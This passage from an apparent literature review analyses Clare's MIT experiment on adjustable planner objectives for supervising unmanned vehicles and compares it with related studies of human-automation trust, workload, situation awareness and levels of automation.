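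Even so, the violations deserve more weight than a simple count would give them. Clare and colleagues describe them as more serious than any error operators made with the other two interfaces, and that seems right. Finding one more target in the first five minutes does not make up for firing on something the operator had orders not to attack. The problem would not show up in any of the four mission totals either, because a forbidden strike still counts as a hostile target destroyed.

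### How often operators changed the goals

Single-objective operators changed the planner's goals an average of 28.3 times per 20-minute mission, compared with 12.4 times for multi-objective operators. This is one of the few differences between the interfaces that remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests Clare ran.

The orders changed only three times in one mission and not at all in the other, so entering new orders accounts for a small part of these totals. Operators seem to have used the controls mostly to adjust one plan after another. According to Clare, single-objective operators had to keep trying different goals until the planner proposed something acceptable. Even when the orders stayed the same, they also had to alternate between tracking and destruction, which multi-objective operators could select together. Four of the ten single-objective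 operators complained in writing about being limited to one priority, and others complained aloud during training.

The averages also imply that the groups opened the comparison screen at fairly similar rates, about 33 times per mission with the single-objective interface and 28 with the multi-objective one. However, single-objective operators changed the goals on 67% of their visits, compared with 36% for multi-objective operators.

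Clare then used regressions to look for habits and personal characteristics that predicted good results. A regression estimates how much an outcome changes with one factor while the others in the model stay the same. Each additional goal change was associated with 1.2 points more area covered, but each additional change *per visit* to the comparison screen was associated with 38.2 points less.

These two results are compatible because the total number of changes is the number of visits to the planner multiplied by the changes per visit. Suppose that two undergraduates each change the goals 20 times, one over 40 visits and the other over 20. The model predicts that the first will cover 72% of the area and the second 53%. If both instead make 32 visits, but one changes the goals 10 times and the other 30 times, the model predicts 67% for both. Returning to the planner more often was therefore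 associated with covering more area, whereas changing the goals more often had almost no association with area covered near the number of visits that operators typically made.

Clare thought that operators who made fewer changes per visit had more time to watch the map and so made better decisions. The arithmetic fits at least as well with frequent replanning having helped the vehicles to search. Both explanations are uncertain, because the regression procedure selected its predictors from ten candidates and apparently used data from no more than 20 people. The regression figures for targets found and hostile targets destroyed match the averages of the two adjustable groups, not those of all 30 participants. The procedure also found that area covered fell by 6.7 points for each step in education category, from undergraduate to master's student to doctoral student to non-student. At most 12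 of these people were in a category above undergraduate.

Operators who changed the goals on a larger share of their visits tracked targets for less of the time. In the regression, each additional percentage point of visits with a change predicted 0.13 points less tracking. This may simply reflect the difference between the two adjustable groups, because Clare did not include the type of interface among the candidate predictors. The single-objective group's share of visits with a change was 31 points higher, which would predict about 4 points less tracking. The actual gap, averaged over both missions, was about 5 points. Single-objective operators could not keep tracking selected while they pursued anything else, and that alone could explain both the extra changes and the poorer tracking.

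### How operators rated themselves

After each mission, operators rated their own performance and their confidence in the plans they had created, both on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Mission | Fixed-objective | Single-objective | Multi-objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Constant orders | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| | Changing orders | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Confidence | Constant orders | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
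| | Changing orders | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The multi-objective group rated itself significantly higher than each of the other groups on both questions. On the performance scale, 3 meant "satisfactory" and 4 meant "good". The single-objective and fixed-objective groups did not differ significantly, so some control over the goals was not enough to raise the ratings. Both publications conclude that operators clearly preferred the multi-objective interface, although no participant had used more than one interface.

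These ratings matter because a supervisor who trusts a planner too much will approve bad plans, and one who trusts it too little will waste time correcting good ones. Trust in automation is calibrated when it matches how well the automation works. An interface that raises confidence without improving results could therefore make supervision worse.

It isn't clear that this happened at MIT. Under constant orders, the multi-objective group averaged better than the fixed-objective group on all four mission totals, so its operators may have been right to think they had done somewhat better. Their higher ratings are harder to justify against the single-objective group, which found slightly more targets and destroyed slightly more hostile ones in that mission but rated its own performance 0.8 points lower. The fixed-objective group's ratings also barely changed between missions, from 2.8 to 3.0,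 although the share of targets it found rose from 72% to 90%. Neither publication reports whether the operators who rated themselves highest also performed best, which would be a proper test of calibration.

Operators with more control over the goals were not significantly more satisfied with the planner. In the survey, confidence referred to "the plans that you created", while satisfaction referred to the plans that the automated planner created. Multi-objective operators may have felt better about their own part in the work without thinking better of the software.

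Their comments support this. A fixed-objective operator wrote that the planner was fast but did not produce an optimal plan. A single-objective operator could not understand why it left tasks unassigned while some vehicles seemed idle. A multi-objective operator made the harshest complaint the article quotes, writing "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things" and feeling that a lot of the decision-making was hidden.

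Clare and colleagues point out that participants had about 45 minutes to learn the system and probably did not know all the planner's constraints. They also report that trust fell when a plan seemed illogical, whatever its quality. Fifty-three percent of all participants wrote that they wanted to assign particular vehicles to particular tasks themselves, which none of the three interfaces allowed.

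## Did goal control speed up responses to secondary tasks?

Operators who could change the planner's goals replied much faster to one chat question in the mission with changing orders, and the multi-objective group may also have been faster on another. Clare and colleagues took this as a sign of spare mental capacity. But response times did not differ significantly for two other timed prompts in that mission, or for any prompt under constant orders.

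| Time | Prompt | Orders at that point | Fixed-objective | Single-objective | Multi-objective | Overall p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235 s | Chat question | Cover area; destroy nothing | 21.8 s | 8.9 s | 8.8 s | 0.001 |
| 300 s | Create a search task | Search two quadrants, then track | – | – | – | Not significant |
| 725 s | Create a search task | Track, then save fuel, then destroy | – | – | – | Not significant |
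| 1,104 s | Chat question | Destroy all hostile targets | 11.5 s | 10.2 s | 6.2 s | 0.048 |

At 235 seconds, the median reply took 24.7 seconds in the fixed-objective group, compared with 7.9 in the single-objective group and 6.2 in the multi-objective group, so the gap does not come from one or two slow people. The published averages and spreads imply that the fixed-objective group was slower than either of the others by roughly 5 to 21 seconds (95% confidence interval).

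This result also remains significant, narrowly, after a strict correction for multiple testing. Clare counted about 36 tests in the thesis and calculated a corrected significance threshold of 0.0014. His list of results that meet this threshold omits the 235-second question, whose p-value he rounded to 0.001, but the test statistic he reports (F = 8.84, with 2 and 26 degrees of freedom) gives a p-value of about 0.0012. No other difference between the interfaces in workload or awareness remains significant after the correction.

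The result at 1,104 seconds is much weaker. The reported p-value for the multi-objective group against the fixed-objective group is 0.022, but this matches an uncorrected test, as do the p-values for early targets found. Correcting for the three pairwise comparisons raises it to about 0.055, and raises the p-value for the multi-objective group against the single-objective group from 0.056 to about 0.13.

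At 235 seconds, both adjustable groups were fast, but at 1,104 seconds the single-objective group was almost as slow as the fixed-objective one. The operators' orders might explain this difference. Early in the mission, they had one main goal, which they could set with either adjustable interface. Near the end, they needed to combine tracking and destruction, which only the multi-objective interface allowed. But if this explanation is right, the multi-objective group should also have been clearly faster at 725 seconds, when the orders ranked three goals, and there was no significant difference at that point.

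The prompts to create search tasks may have been poor secondary tasks. Drawing a search area was part of the mission, so operators had reason to do it promptly even when they were busy. The prompt at 300 seconds also coincided with new orders to search two quadrants, and may have been the same message. Operators with goal control then had to change the planner's priorities as well as draw the search areas, which could have cancelled any advantage.

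### Busy time and self-rated workload

Utilisation (p = 0.34), time on the comparison screen (p = 0.15) and self-rated workload (p = 0.41) did not differ significantly between the interfaces, contrary to Clare's predictions.

| Utilisation | Fixed-objective | Single-objective | Multi-objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant orders | 40.1% | 42.8% | 38.5% |
| Changing orders | 44.9% | 45.8% | 40.8% |

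The multi-objective group was the least busy in both missions. Under changing orders, its utilisation was 4.1 percentage points below the fixed-objective group's (95% confidence interval from about 11 points lower to 2 points higher). Eleven points is more than two minutes of a 20-minute mission, so the experiment cannot rule out a useful time saving. The comparison between missions was more sensitive because every operator supervised both, and it detected a smaller difference, a rise in utilisation of about three points when the orders changed (p = 0.03).

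Changing the goals took some time. In a regression, each additional goal change was associated with 0.4 points more utilisation, or about five seconds of work. The single-objective group made about 16 more changes per mission than the multi-objective group, which would predict a utilisation gap of about six points, but the actual gap was between four and five. Clare suspected that single-objective operators were working harder, even though their time on the comparison screen did not show it.

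The self-ratings are a crude measure here. Operators were asked "How busy did you feel during the mission?" and answered on a five-step scale from idle to extremely busy. This measures something closer to utilisation than to mental effort, and a single rating covered 20 minutes. Each person also rated only one interface, and people use such scales differently, as Clare acknowledged.

### Why replies could be faster without less busy time

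A fixed-objective operator might watch the map while trying to remember which targets the planner must not strike. This would count as idle time in the utilisation measure, but it would leave the operator less attention for a message. This is how goal control could free mental capacity without changing utilisation, as Clare and colleagues suggest.

But the same data could arise without any difference in mental capacity, because an interface that divides the work into shorter tasks would speed up replies even if the work were just as demanding. Suppose two operators are each busy for nine minutes of a 20-minute mission, a utilisation of 45%. The first does 108 five-second tasks, the second does 18 thirty-second tasks, and both finish their current task before answering a message. A message sent at a random moment has a 45% chance of arriving during a task, and on average half of that task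 remains. The first operator therefore takes an average of 1.1 seconds to turn to the message, and the second takes 6.8 seconds.

Operators may also have given the messages different priorities. The $100 prize went to the person with the best mission performance, so an operator with attention to spare could reasonably have focused on the vehicles and answered the message later. A slow reply therefore doesn't prove that the operator lacked the capacity to reply sooner.

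### The same questions measured awareness

The accuracy of the chat answers was one of the experiment's measures of situation awareness. The accuracy scores in the changing-orders mission are consistent with two questions per operator, so they probably come from the same two questions in the table of response times.

The speed and accuracy of replies are not independent evidence for goal control, because already knowing the answer helps with both, and an operator who is busy when the question arrives may reply late and then guess. The multi-objective group was the most accurate and, on average, the fastest, so its members do not seem to have gained speed by answering carelessly. But this doesn't show whether they had more capacity, knew more about the mission, or both. Neither publication reports whether the fastest people were also the most accurate.

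Awareness can also improve performance on an unrelated secondary task. In *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (Petersen, Robert and colleagues, 2019), 30 people supervised a simulated self-driving car while searching a touchscreen for a letter Q among Os. In different sessions, the car gave no warning of stopped vehicles ahead, a spoken status update, or an update with a suggested action. Messages that supported awareness increased trust in the car and improved performance on the letter task. Petersen and colleagues argue that drivers who trust the car can check the road less often. The suggested action may also have helped by sparing drivers a decision, separately from any benefit of awareness.

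At MIT, operators with goal control were not significantly more satisfied with the planner's proposals. This gives little support to a similar explanation, that goal control sped up their replies by making them more willing to leave the planner alone.

### Strike requests as another explanation

During the first ten minutes, fixed-objective operators had to refuse requests for forbidden strikes and remember which targets to relabel. The other groups had almost none of this work. The requests may have delayed the fixed-objective operators' replies to the chat question at 235 seconds, but this is an inference because neither publication reports when the refusals took place.

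The large delay appeared while strikes were forbidden and before the orders first changed at 300 seconds, so difficulty in adapting the planner to new orders cannot explain it. The fixed planner was already unsuited to the orders at the start. There was no significant delay under constant orders, which allowed strikes throughout.

However, refusing a request should take only a few seconds. The requests could explain a typical delay of more than ten seconds only if they clustered around the chat question for most of the group or still affected operators after the click. They could have clustered, because the targets followed the same routes for everyone and all ten operators had the same planner. The simulator's logs and the researchers' screen recordings could show whether they did.

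There is some evidence that demands can have a lasting effect. In two studies reported in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), a total of 34 people watched seven-second clips of drone swarms. In each clip one drone disappeared, and participants named its colour and rated their workload. After a small decrease in the number of drones, ratings tended to be as high as or higher than when the number had stayed the same, while accuracy showed no clear pattern. The evidence is modest because it rests on patterns in the averages, with no significance tests reported. Participants also had no secondary task, so the studies cannot show whether a recent burst of work slows replies.

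Comparing the two adjustable interfaces avoids the problem of strike requests, but their average response times at 235 seconds differed by only a tenth of a second. The strongest response-time result therefore depends entirely on a comparison with the fixed-objective group, whose planner lacked goal control but also differed in other ways.

### Other studies of supervision with a second task

A secondary task unrelated to the main task avoids the double use of the chat questions. In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 people collect rocks with a simulated robot arm on the Moon. In one mode, participants steered the arm with a joystick. In the other, they looked at a rock or a destination and pressed a button, and the robot made the movement. In two-thirds of the trials, they also had to respond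 to spoken alerts that came every 8 to 15 seconds. Some alerts needed only an acknowledgement, while others required pressing one button for high temperature and another for low oxygen.

Supervisory control reduced the average time per rock from 47.7 to 18.4 seconds and self-rated workload on the NASA Task Load Index from 32.5 to 18.3 out of 100. Yet He and colleagues detected no difference in how quickly or accurately participants responded to the alerts. The alerts slowed the main task more under joystick control. Assuming they did not lengthen the supervised trials, they would have lengthened the joystick trials by about 8%. Participants may have answered the alerts promptly in both modes and put off controlling the arm.

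In the MIT results, some reply times differed but self-rated workload did not, which is the opposite of the robot-arm pattern. The studies' designs may explain part of this contrast. Participants in the robot-arm study rated the two modes after using both, so they could compare them directly and already knew which was faster. They also responded to audible alerts by pressing a button, whereas MIT operators had to read a question, often check the map, and type an answer, which competes more directly with supervising vehicles on a screen. Switching from a joystick to supervisory control is also a much larger change than adding goal control to a planner that already does the routing. Still, the robot-arm study shows that workload can differ even when response times are equal, so the non-significant results for the MIT search tasks do not establish that workload was the same.

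What the automation does also affects how people divide their attention. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), Mangalindan and Srivastava had 11 people keep a cursor on a moving ball while they supervised a robot collecting items from shelves. The robot sometimes stopped to ask for help, and participants could also take over from it. They averaged 89% on the tracking task when the ball was slow and 82% at normal speed, but always scored below 75% when they interrupted the robot.

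Mangalindan and Srivastava then fitted a model to the tracking scores. Scores were generally two to three points lower after the robot failed, which they attribute to people watching the robot more closely. They were generally about two points higher when the robot asked for help, since participants could finish tracking while it waited. These estimates are rough because there were so few participants, and each effect reversed in one of the four combinations of conditions.

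The same thing could have happened at MIT. Fixed-objective operators would see a planner that keeps requesting forbidden strikes as making mistakes, so they would have good reason to watch it more closely and answer messages later. Goal control would then speed up replies by preventing those mistakes, but a fixed planner that followed the order not to strike would also speed them up.

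## What did other experiments with adjustable objectives find?

The operators in the MIT experiment changed their planner's goals while the vehicles were moving. In other experiments, people adjusted objectives for scheduling unmanned aircraft, assigning missiles and diverting airliners. Participants usually liked the extra control, but it did not reliably improve their plans, and the researchers rarely tested its effect on situation awareness.

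### Sliders for planning air missions

Clare describes an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, reported in *The Design and Evaluation of Human-Guided Algorithms for Mission Planning* (2007). Six participants scheduled several unmanned aircraft against targets whose values and risks they knew in advance. Some interfaces had sliders for weighting five factors: total target value, risk, share of the available missiles used, distance and mission time. The algorithm took 20 to 30 seconds for each search, and participants had up to 15 minutes to finish planning.

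The instructions encouraged participants to maximise target value and minimise mission time. An interface without adjustable weights produced the best plans by those two measures, but participants gave the highest rating to the interface that gave them the most control over the objective function. They found the sliders intuitive and trusted the planner's solutions more.

The lower scores are weak evidence against adjustable weights, because the researchers may have scored plans by the same combination of value and time that the fixed planner already maximised. If so, changing the weights could not raise the score unless the algorithm had missed the best plan. Otherwise, adjusting the weights can raise the score only if the planner's original formula differs from the researchers' measure, as it may when orders change partway through a mission.

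Two invented plans show how a sensible choice can lower the score. Plan F rates 0.90 for target value, 0.80 for speed and 0.20 for safety, while plan G rates 0.85, 0.70 and 0.90. If the experimenters' score counts only value and speed, plan F totals 1.70 and plan G 1.55. A participant who also gives safety full weight gets plan G, because the totals become 1.90 for F and 2.45 for G. The experimenters would record a worse plan, although the participant gave up a little value and speed for a lot of safety.

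Something like this probably happened, since participants confirmed in discussions after the experiment that they had set their own tolerance for risk and had considered more than value and time. Clare takes this as another sign that automated planners can be brittle. But the participants' priorities also went beyond their instructions. If a commander wants only value and speed, sliders let the person using them depart from the orders.

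Clare cites a thesis by Thomer (2007), a co-author of the Forest paper, for the participants' ratings. The thesis evaluates a planner with controls and displays that Thomer designed to help people judge how much to trust it. The design significantly affected trust, the algorithm's performance and, in some cases, the quality of the final plans. Because the design combined controls with displays, these effects cannot be attributed to adjustable weights alone. Thomer concluded that people needed more information about the algorithm and its solutions to calibrate their trust properly.

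### Ranked criteria for missile planning

Bruni and Cummings had people match Tomahawk cruise missiles with planned missions. In one of their interfaces, according to Clare, the operator chose and ranked criteria, and the ranking adjusted the weights in the objective function. The software then matched missiles to missions with a heuristic search, which uses quick rules that usually find a workable plan but may miss the best one. The operator could edit the matches by hand.

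The hardest order in the MIT experiment had three goals, which operators could select but not rank. A ranking would have suited that order, but it helps only if the software converts it into suitable weights. In the invented example for that order, plan D tracks every target, while plan E gives up one in five to save fuel. With the weight for tracking at 1.0, the planner chooses D over E only if the weight for fuel is below 0.5. If the designer gave second place a weight of 0.8, the planner would still give up targets to save fuel, and the operator might not know why.

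Clare reports no significant difference in performance between the ranked criteria and a more manual method. Producing a plan with the ranked criteria took significantly fewer information-processing steps. Clare reasonably treats this as a reduction in workload, but some steps are more demanding than others. Judging whether a finished plan is good may take more thought than making several simple matches.

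In *Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation Decision Support Systems*, Cummings and Bruni (2010) compared three ways of dividing mission planning between a person and the software. None was clearly best across the study's measures. Cummings and Bruni concluded that the choice should depend on advantages and drawbacks, including the effects on workload and overall mission performance.

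These studies reveal little about supervision during a live mission. The researchers timed the participants, but nobody had to decide within seconds. The situation also did not change during planning, so an operator could take time to study the list of missiles without missing anything.

### New orders with 90 seconds left

In another experiment on missile planning, the orders did change partway through. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues analysed data from 16 people, mostly from MIT, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. Participants had too few missiles for all the missions. They could match missiles with missions by hand, or select a criterion and have the software propose the matches.

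Some rules were constraints. A missile had to have the right navigation equipment and warhead for its mission, and the software's solutions always met this requirement. Other considerations could be traded off: the priority of the mission, the probability of hitting the target and the number of days before the ship was due back in port. The software considered only some of these, and the researchers told participants that its solutions would probably not be optimal.

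Each participant completed two five-minute scenarios. In one, the orders stayed the same. In the other, a message after three and a half minutes reversed the priorities, so that the least important missions became the most important. Participants had 90 seconds left to revise their plans.

The odds of using the automation more were twice as high in the scenario with the reversal (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42 times). For example, if 40% of people would use it at least once under constant orders, doubling the odds would raise that to 57% (interval 44% to 70%). Automation use did not differ significantly between the two scenarios during the first three and a half minutes, which suggests that the new orders caused the increase.

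Boussemart and colleagues attribute the increase to time pressure. But reversing the priorities also made the existing plan obsolete, so participants might have rerun the software even with plenty of time. A third scenario, with reversed priorities and another five minutes, would distinguish between these explanations.

Overall performance did not differ significantly between the scenarios. The researchers suggest that the pressure may have been too mild to affect performance, or that the automation made up for it. They could not tell which, because the automation was available in both scenarios. For the same reason, the experiment shows when people choose to use an adjustable planner, but not whether they do better with one.

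The interviews afterwards reveal more about the difficulty of using such a planner. Several participants said they realised they should have used the automation after the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Others had refused to use it because they didn't know the algorithm and thought they could do better by hand. Based on their observations, the researchers thought these participants had the most trouble with the new orders. The best performer in the reversed scenario, by contrast, trusted the software to be good enough, ran it when the new orders arrived and changed the assignments of two missiles.

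One person's success is only an anecdote, but the participants who froze point to a practical problem with goal control. Supervisors are most likely to need it just after their orders change, when they must also understand the new orders and fix an outdated plan. More training might help, since participants performed better in whichever scenario came second.

### Preset weights for diverting airliners

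In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, NASA researchers Brandt, Lachter and colleagues tested adjustable weights with four airline dispatchers and two pilots, who followed up to 30 simulated airliners from a ground station. The dispatchers had a median of 11 years' experience, and both pilots had flown more than 10,000 hours.

When an aircraft had to divert, the operator selected a play, a preset routine for a type of event. The play started a planner that ranked airports by factors such as risk, fuel, distance, arrival time and medical facilities, using preset weights for that event. In a medical emergency, the planner gave extra weight to arrival time and to the distance between the airport and a hospital. In one example, it recommended Cheyenne, which had a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but its trauma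 centre was further from the airport.

Each participant supervised two 50-minute scenarios, each with about six diversions. They used an enhanced display in one and a basic display in the other. The enhanced display showed the weights and how each airport rated on each factor. Participants could move sliders to change the weights, rerun the planner and see whether its recommendation changed. They also had an electronic checklist. With the basic display, they saw the ranked airports and used a paper checklist.

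The enhanced display also added a table of reasons and a checklist, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of control over the weights. Accounts of the basic display differ. Brandt and colleagues write that both conditions had a window with weather, runway information and reasons for the top recommendation. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, in which Strybel, Keeler and colleagues analysed the participants' behaviour in the same simulation, lists weather but no reasoning for the basic version.

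The basic condition was also not a true fixed-objective interface. Operators selected plays in both conditions, so they could already direct the planner towards the needs of an emergency. They could not see or adjust the weights with the basic display.

### How the dispatchers and pilots rated the displays

All six participants preferred the enhanced display. On a scale from 1 (full preference for the basic display) to 9 (full preference for the enhanced display), their ratings averaged 8.67 for ensuring the situation awareness the task required and 8.33 for reducing workload. They also rated the adjustable weights as useful for choosing an airport (8.33 out of 9). One participant liked being able "to see why" as well as to change the weights, which suggests the information was part of the appeal.

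These ratings are opinions about displays, and Brandt and colleagues did not test what participants knew. Participants could also easily tell which display was new, which may have made their ratings more generous. The researchers stated that their main aim was to demonstrate the features and gather feedback.

Ratings given right after each scenario were less one-sided. With the enhanced display, participants were significantly more confident that they had chosen appropriate diversions (7.83 compared with 6.33, p = 0.01). They were also more confident in the planner's recommendations, but not significantly so (6.67 compared with 5.33, p = 0.17). The multi-objective operators at MIT showed a similar pattern.

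Participants were still reluctant to let the planner make the decision. One thought it needed "some TLC to be trusted". Neither publication reports whether participants chose better airports with the enhanced display, so it is unclear whether their greater confidence in their own choices was justified.

### Where the extra time went

Strybel and colleagues also asked participants to rate their workload at regular intervals during the scenarios. Ratings were lower with the enhanced display, which participants later said they preferred, although the researchers report no significance test for the difference. However, participants took longer to make each flight plan change with the enhanced display.

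| Average per flight-plan change | Enhanced display | Basic display | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 101.2 s | 63.7 s | 0.026 |
| Looking at the planner's recommendations | 53.6 s | 27.5 s | 0.009 |
| Looking at the traffic map | 38.0 s | 20.7 s | 0.10 |
| Looking at other displays | 9.6 s | 15.5 s | 0.06 |

The difference in total time is 37.5 seconds, and the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 68 seconds. Participants made about three timed changes per scenario, so the extra time was about two minutes out of 50. That delay seems acceptable when diverting an airliner. But an operator at MIT who spent an extra half-minute on each of about 30 visits to the comparison screen would have used most of a 20-minute mission.

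Moving the sliders accounts for only part of the extra time. When participants left the sliders alone, they still looked at the planner's recommendations for 41.9 seconds, 14.4 seconds longer than with the basic display (p = 0.08). This is a little over half of the 26-second gap for all changes. Participants probably spent these 14.4 seconds reading the table of factors and weights, so information about the planner takes up operators' attention even if they never use it to change anything.

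The other displays showed the flight instruments, airport charts and a national map. Strybel and colleagues suggest that the time operators spent looking at them might indicate how much they checked the planner's recommendations against other sources. If so, the enhanced display may have made people check less. However, the difference in viewing time was just short of significant, and operators may have looked elsewhere less simply because the enhanced display put the relevant facts beside each recommendation.

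A dispatcher with the enhanced display might understand the planner better but know less about the condition of the aircraft, and an overall rating of situation awareness would not show this difference. Strybel and colleagues say an evaluation should cover situation awareness, but they measured only workload, time, gaze and use of the sliders.

### How often people moved the sliders

Participants in the NASA simulation mostly accepted the preset weights.

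| Event | Participants who changed a weight, of 6 | Factors they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fire in a lavatory | 5 | Distance |
| Bad weather at the destination | 2 | Distance, arrival time |
| Fire in a wheel well | 1 | Arrival time |
| Medical emergency | 1 | Distance, arrival time |

On average, each person changed the weights for 1.5 events in 50 minutes. At MIT, even the multi-objective operators changed the goals about 12 times in 20 minutes. The jobs were very different, but the presets probably also explain some of the gap, because a dispatcher who selected the right play already had reasonable weights, while an MIT operator had to work out a new setting whenever the priorities changed.

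In the lavatory fire, however, five of the six participants adjusted the weight on distance, so the preset probably did not match what experienced people wanted. The sliders let them correct it during the emergency. But when nearly everyone makes the same correction, the designers should change the preset so that future operators don't have to adjust it during a fire.

Adjustable weights can be useful even if operators seldom touch them, because records of the adjustments can show designers where their assumptions are wrong. If designers corrected those assumptions, operators would need the sliders mainly for unusual cases. Participants seem to have seen the sliders this way too, as they agreed that the weights improved the planner's ability to handle unusual situations (7.83 out of 9).

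### Real vehicles

Clare, Macbeth and Cummings (2012), in *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles*, discuss the effect of changing an objective function in real time, along with outdoor flight tests of a collaborative scheduling system. The flight tests concern the effects of environmental uncertainty and vehicle failures, not whether control over goals improves situation awareness.

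The problem still matters for goal control, because a failure changes which plans are possible but not what the supervisor wants. Suppose one of four vehicles stops working and the planner does not detect it. The planner will keep assigning tasks to that vehicle, whatever the weights. A supervisor who sees targets being lost might conclude that the weight on tracking is too low and raise it, which would take the remaining vehicles away from other work without fixing the cause. To use goal control well, the supervisor has to be able to tell whether poor results come from the planner's priorities or from incorrect information.

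### Alternatives to setting weights

People can also tell a planner how to balance objectives without setting weights. In *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette*, Shaikh and Goodrich present graphical interfaces they designed for choosing a trade-off between competing objectives. An algorithm first identifies the Pareto-optimal solutions, those for which no other solution is better on every objective, and the person then chooses a trade-off from this set.

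Choosing from such a set can reveal compromises that a planner with a weighted sum would never recommend. Of the invented plans from the beginning, plan A scores 0.80 for area and 0.30 for tracking, and plan B scores 0.40 and 0.90. A plan H with 0.58 for area and 0.55 for tracking would belong in the Pareto-optimal set, because plan A is worse at tracking and plan B covers less area. But under any weighting, either A or B would have a higher weighted sum than H.

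Yet no pair of weights puts plan H first. With weights of 1.5 for area and 1.0 for tracking, plans A and B tie at 1.50 and plan H scores 1.42. Any more weight on area favors plan A, and any more on tracking favors plan B. An operator could try many slider settings, see only these two extremes, and not learn that a compromise existed. This limit applies to both sliders and checkboxes when the planner adds up weighted scores and shows only the highest-scoring plan.

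People can also influence a planner without stating their objectives. In *Dancing With Algorithms*, Gutzwiller and Reeder (2021) studied machine learning that uses people's feedback to shape how unmanned vehicles search an area. They report that this interaction made people prefer and trust the learned behaviour more. Feedback suits people who can recognise a good search pattern but cannot describe it in numbers. With a slider, however, the supervisor can see exactly which priority has changed.

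### Which experiments measured awareness

Among the experiments compared below, only the one at MIT scored people's awareness against correct answers. Clare attributes better awareness to the multi-objective interface, although the differences are not statistically significant after the strict correction for multiple testing. The only other evidence on awareness is the NASA participants' preference for the enhanced display, which depends on their own judgement of what they knew.

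| Experiment | Control over objectives | Time available | Was awareness measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT vehicle supervision (Clare) | One or several of five quantities | During 20-minute missions | Yes, by chat answers and relabelled targets |
| Air-mission planning (Forest and colleagues) | Sliders for five factors | Up to 15 minutes, before the mission | Clare reports no measure |
| Missile planning (Bruni and Cummings) | Ranked criteria | Before the mission, with no need to decide in seconds | Clare reports no measure |
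| Missile planning under pressure (Boussemart and colleagues) | Criteria for automatic matching | 5 minutes, with one reversal 90 seconds from the end | No |
| Airliner diversions (Brandt and colleagues; Strybel and colleagues) | Plays with preset weights; sliders on the enhanced display | During 50-minute scenarios | Only by asking which display people preferred |

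## How does setting goals compare with other levels of control?

A supervisor who sets goals leaves more decisions to the automation than one who commands each vehicle, but fewer than one who only watches. Studies of these levels used different missions and measures, so they don't produce a single ranking. They suggest that people can lose awareness when automation decides for them, and that human guidance helps most where the planner is weak. Support for setting goals instead of commanding each vehicle comes more from arithmetic than from experiments.

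### What each level leaves to the supervisor

| Level of control | What the supervisor decides | What the supervisor has to keep track of |
|---|---|---|
| Commanding single vehicles | Each vehicle's route and next action | The position, fuel and current job of every vehicle |
| Assigning tasks | Which jobs the vehicles should do | Targets, unfinished jobs and whether the vehicles have time for them |
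| Setting goals | What makes one plan better than another | The current orders, the planner's settings and any mismatch between them |
| Approving plans | Whether a proposed plan takes effect | What the plan would change and what it leaves out |
| Only monitoring | Whether to raise an alarm | Signs of trouble anywhere in the system |

A supervisor may work at several levels of control at once. The multi-objective operators at MIT set goals, created search tasks and approved plans in the same mission. They lacked only the ability to command a particular vehicle.

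A supervisor who only approves plans may make fewer decisions, but still needs to know most of what went into a plan to judge it well. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes an evaluation by Roth and colleagues in which people understood the plans that software generated for unmanned vehicles but not the reasons behind them, so they couldn't tell how good the plans were or predict the effects of changing them.

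The number of vehicles also matters. Mitchell and colleagues start from a formula that other researchers developed for ground robots:

N = NT / IT + 1

N is the number of robots one person can handle. NT, the neglect time, is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops too far. IT, the interaction time, is how long the person needs to restore that performance. If each robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one person can handle four.

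Mitchell and colleagues consider this too optimistic because it leaves out waiting. A robot may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. Adding this waiting time to IT lowers the result. With 20 seconds of waiting, the same person can handle 60 / (20 + 20) + 1 = 2.5 robots, or two in practice.

With goal control, one interaction can redirect every vehicle. Suppose new orders affect four vehicles and each command takes 20 seconds. Commanding the vehicles one at a time takes 80 seconds, while a goal change that takes 20 seconds can redirect all four at once. The time saving disappears if the planner's new proposal is wrong and the supervisor has to keep adjusting the goals, as the single-objective operators at MIT often did.

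### What people lose when automation decides

Researchers call people "out of the loop" when they have left a task to automation and are poorly prepared to take over if it fails. These people may be out of practice, complacent or missing the feedback they would get from doing the work themselves.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, compared levels of control using a navigation task that an expert system, a program built to make specialist decisions, could partly or fully take over. When the expert system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought they most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from actively working on the problem to passively receiving information.

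One proposed remedy is to automate only part of the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 paper on a dynamic control task, presents intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep people involved. Which part is automated also matters. In an experiment reported in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (Kaber and Endsley, 2004), control alternated between a person and a computer. People had better awareness when the computer helped with decisions than when it took over monitoring or carrying out actions.

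The MIT planner is hard to place on a simple scale from less to more automation. It helps with decisions, which seems favorable, but the vehicles carry out nearly all the actions.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. As automation took over more of a task, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but situation awareness and performance during automation failures got worse. These losses were most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

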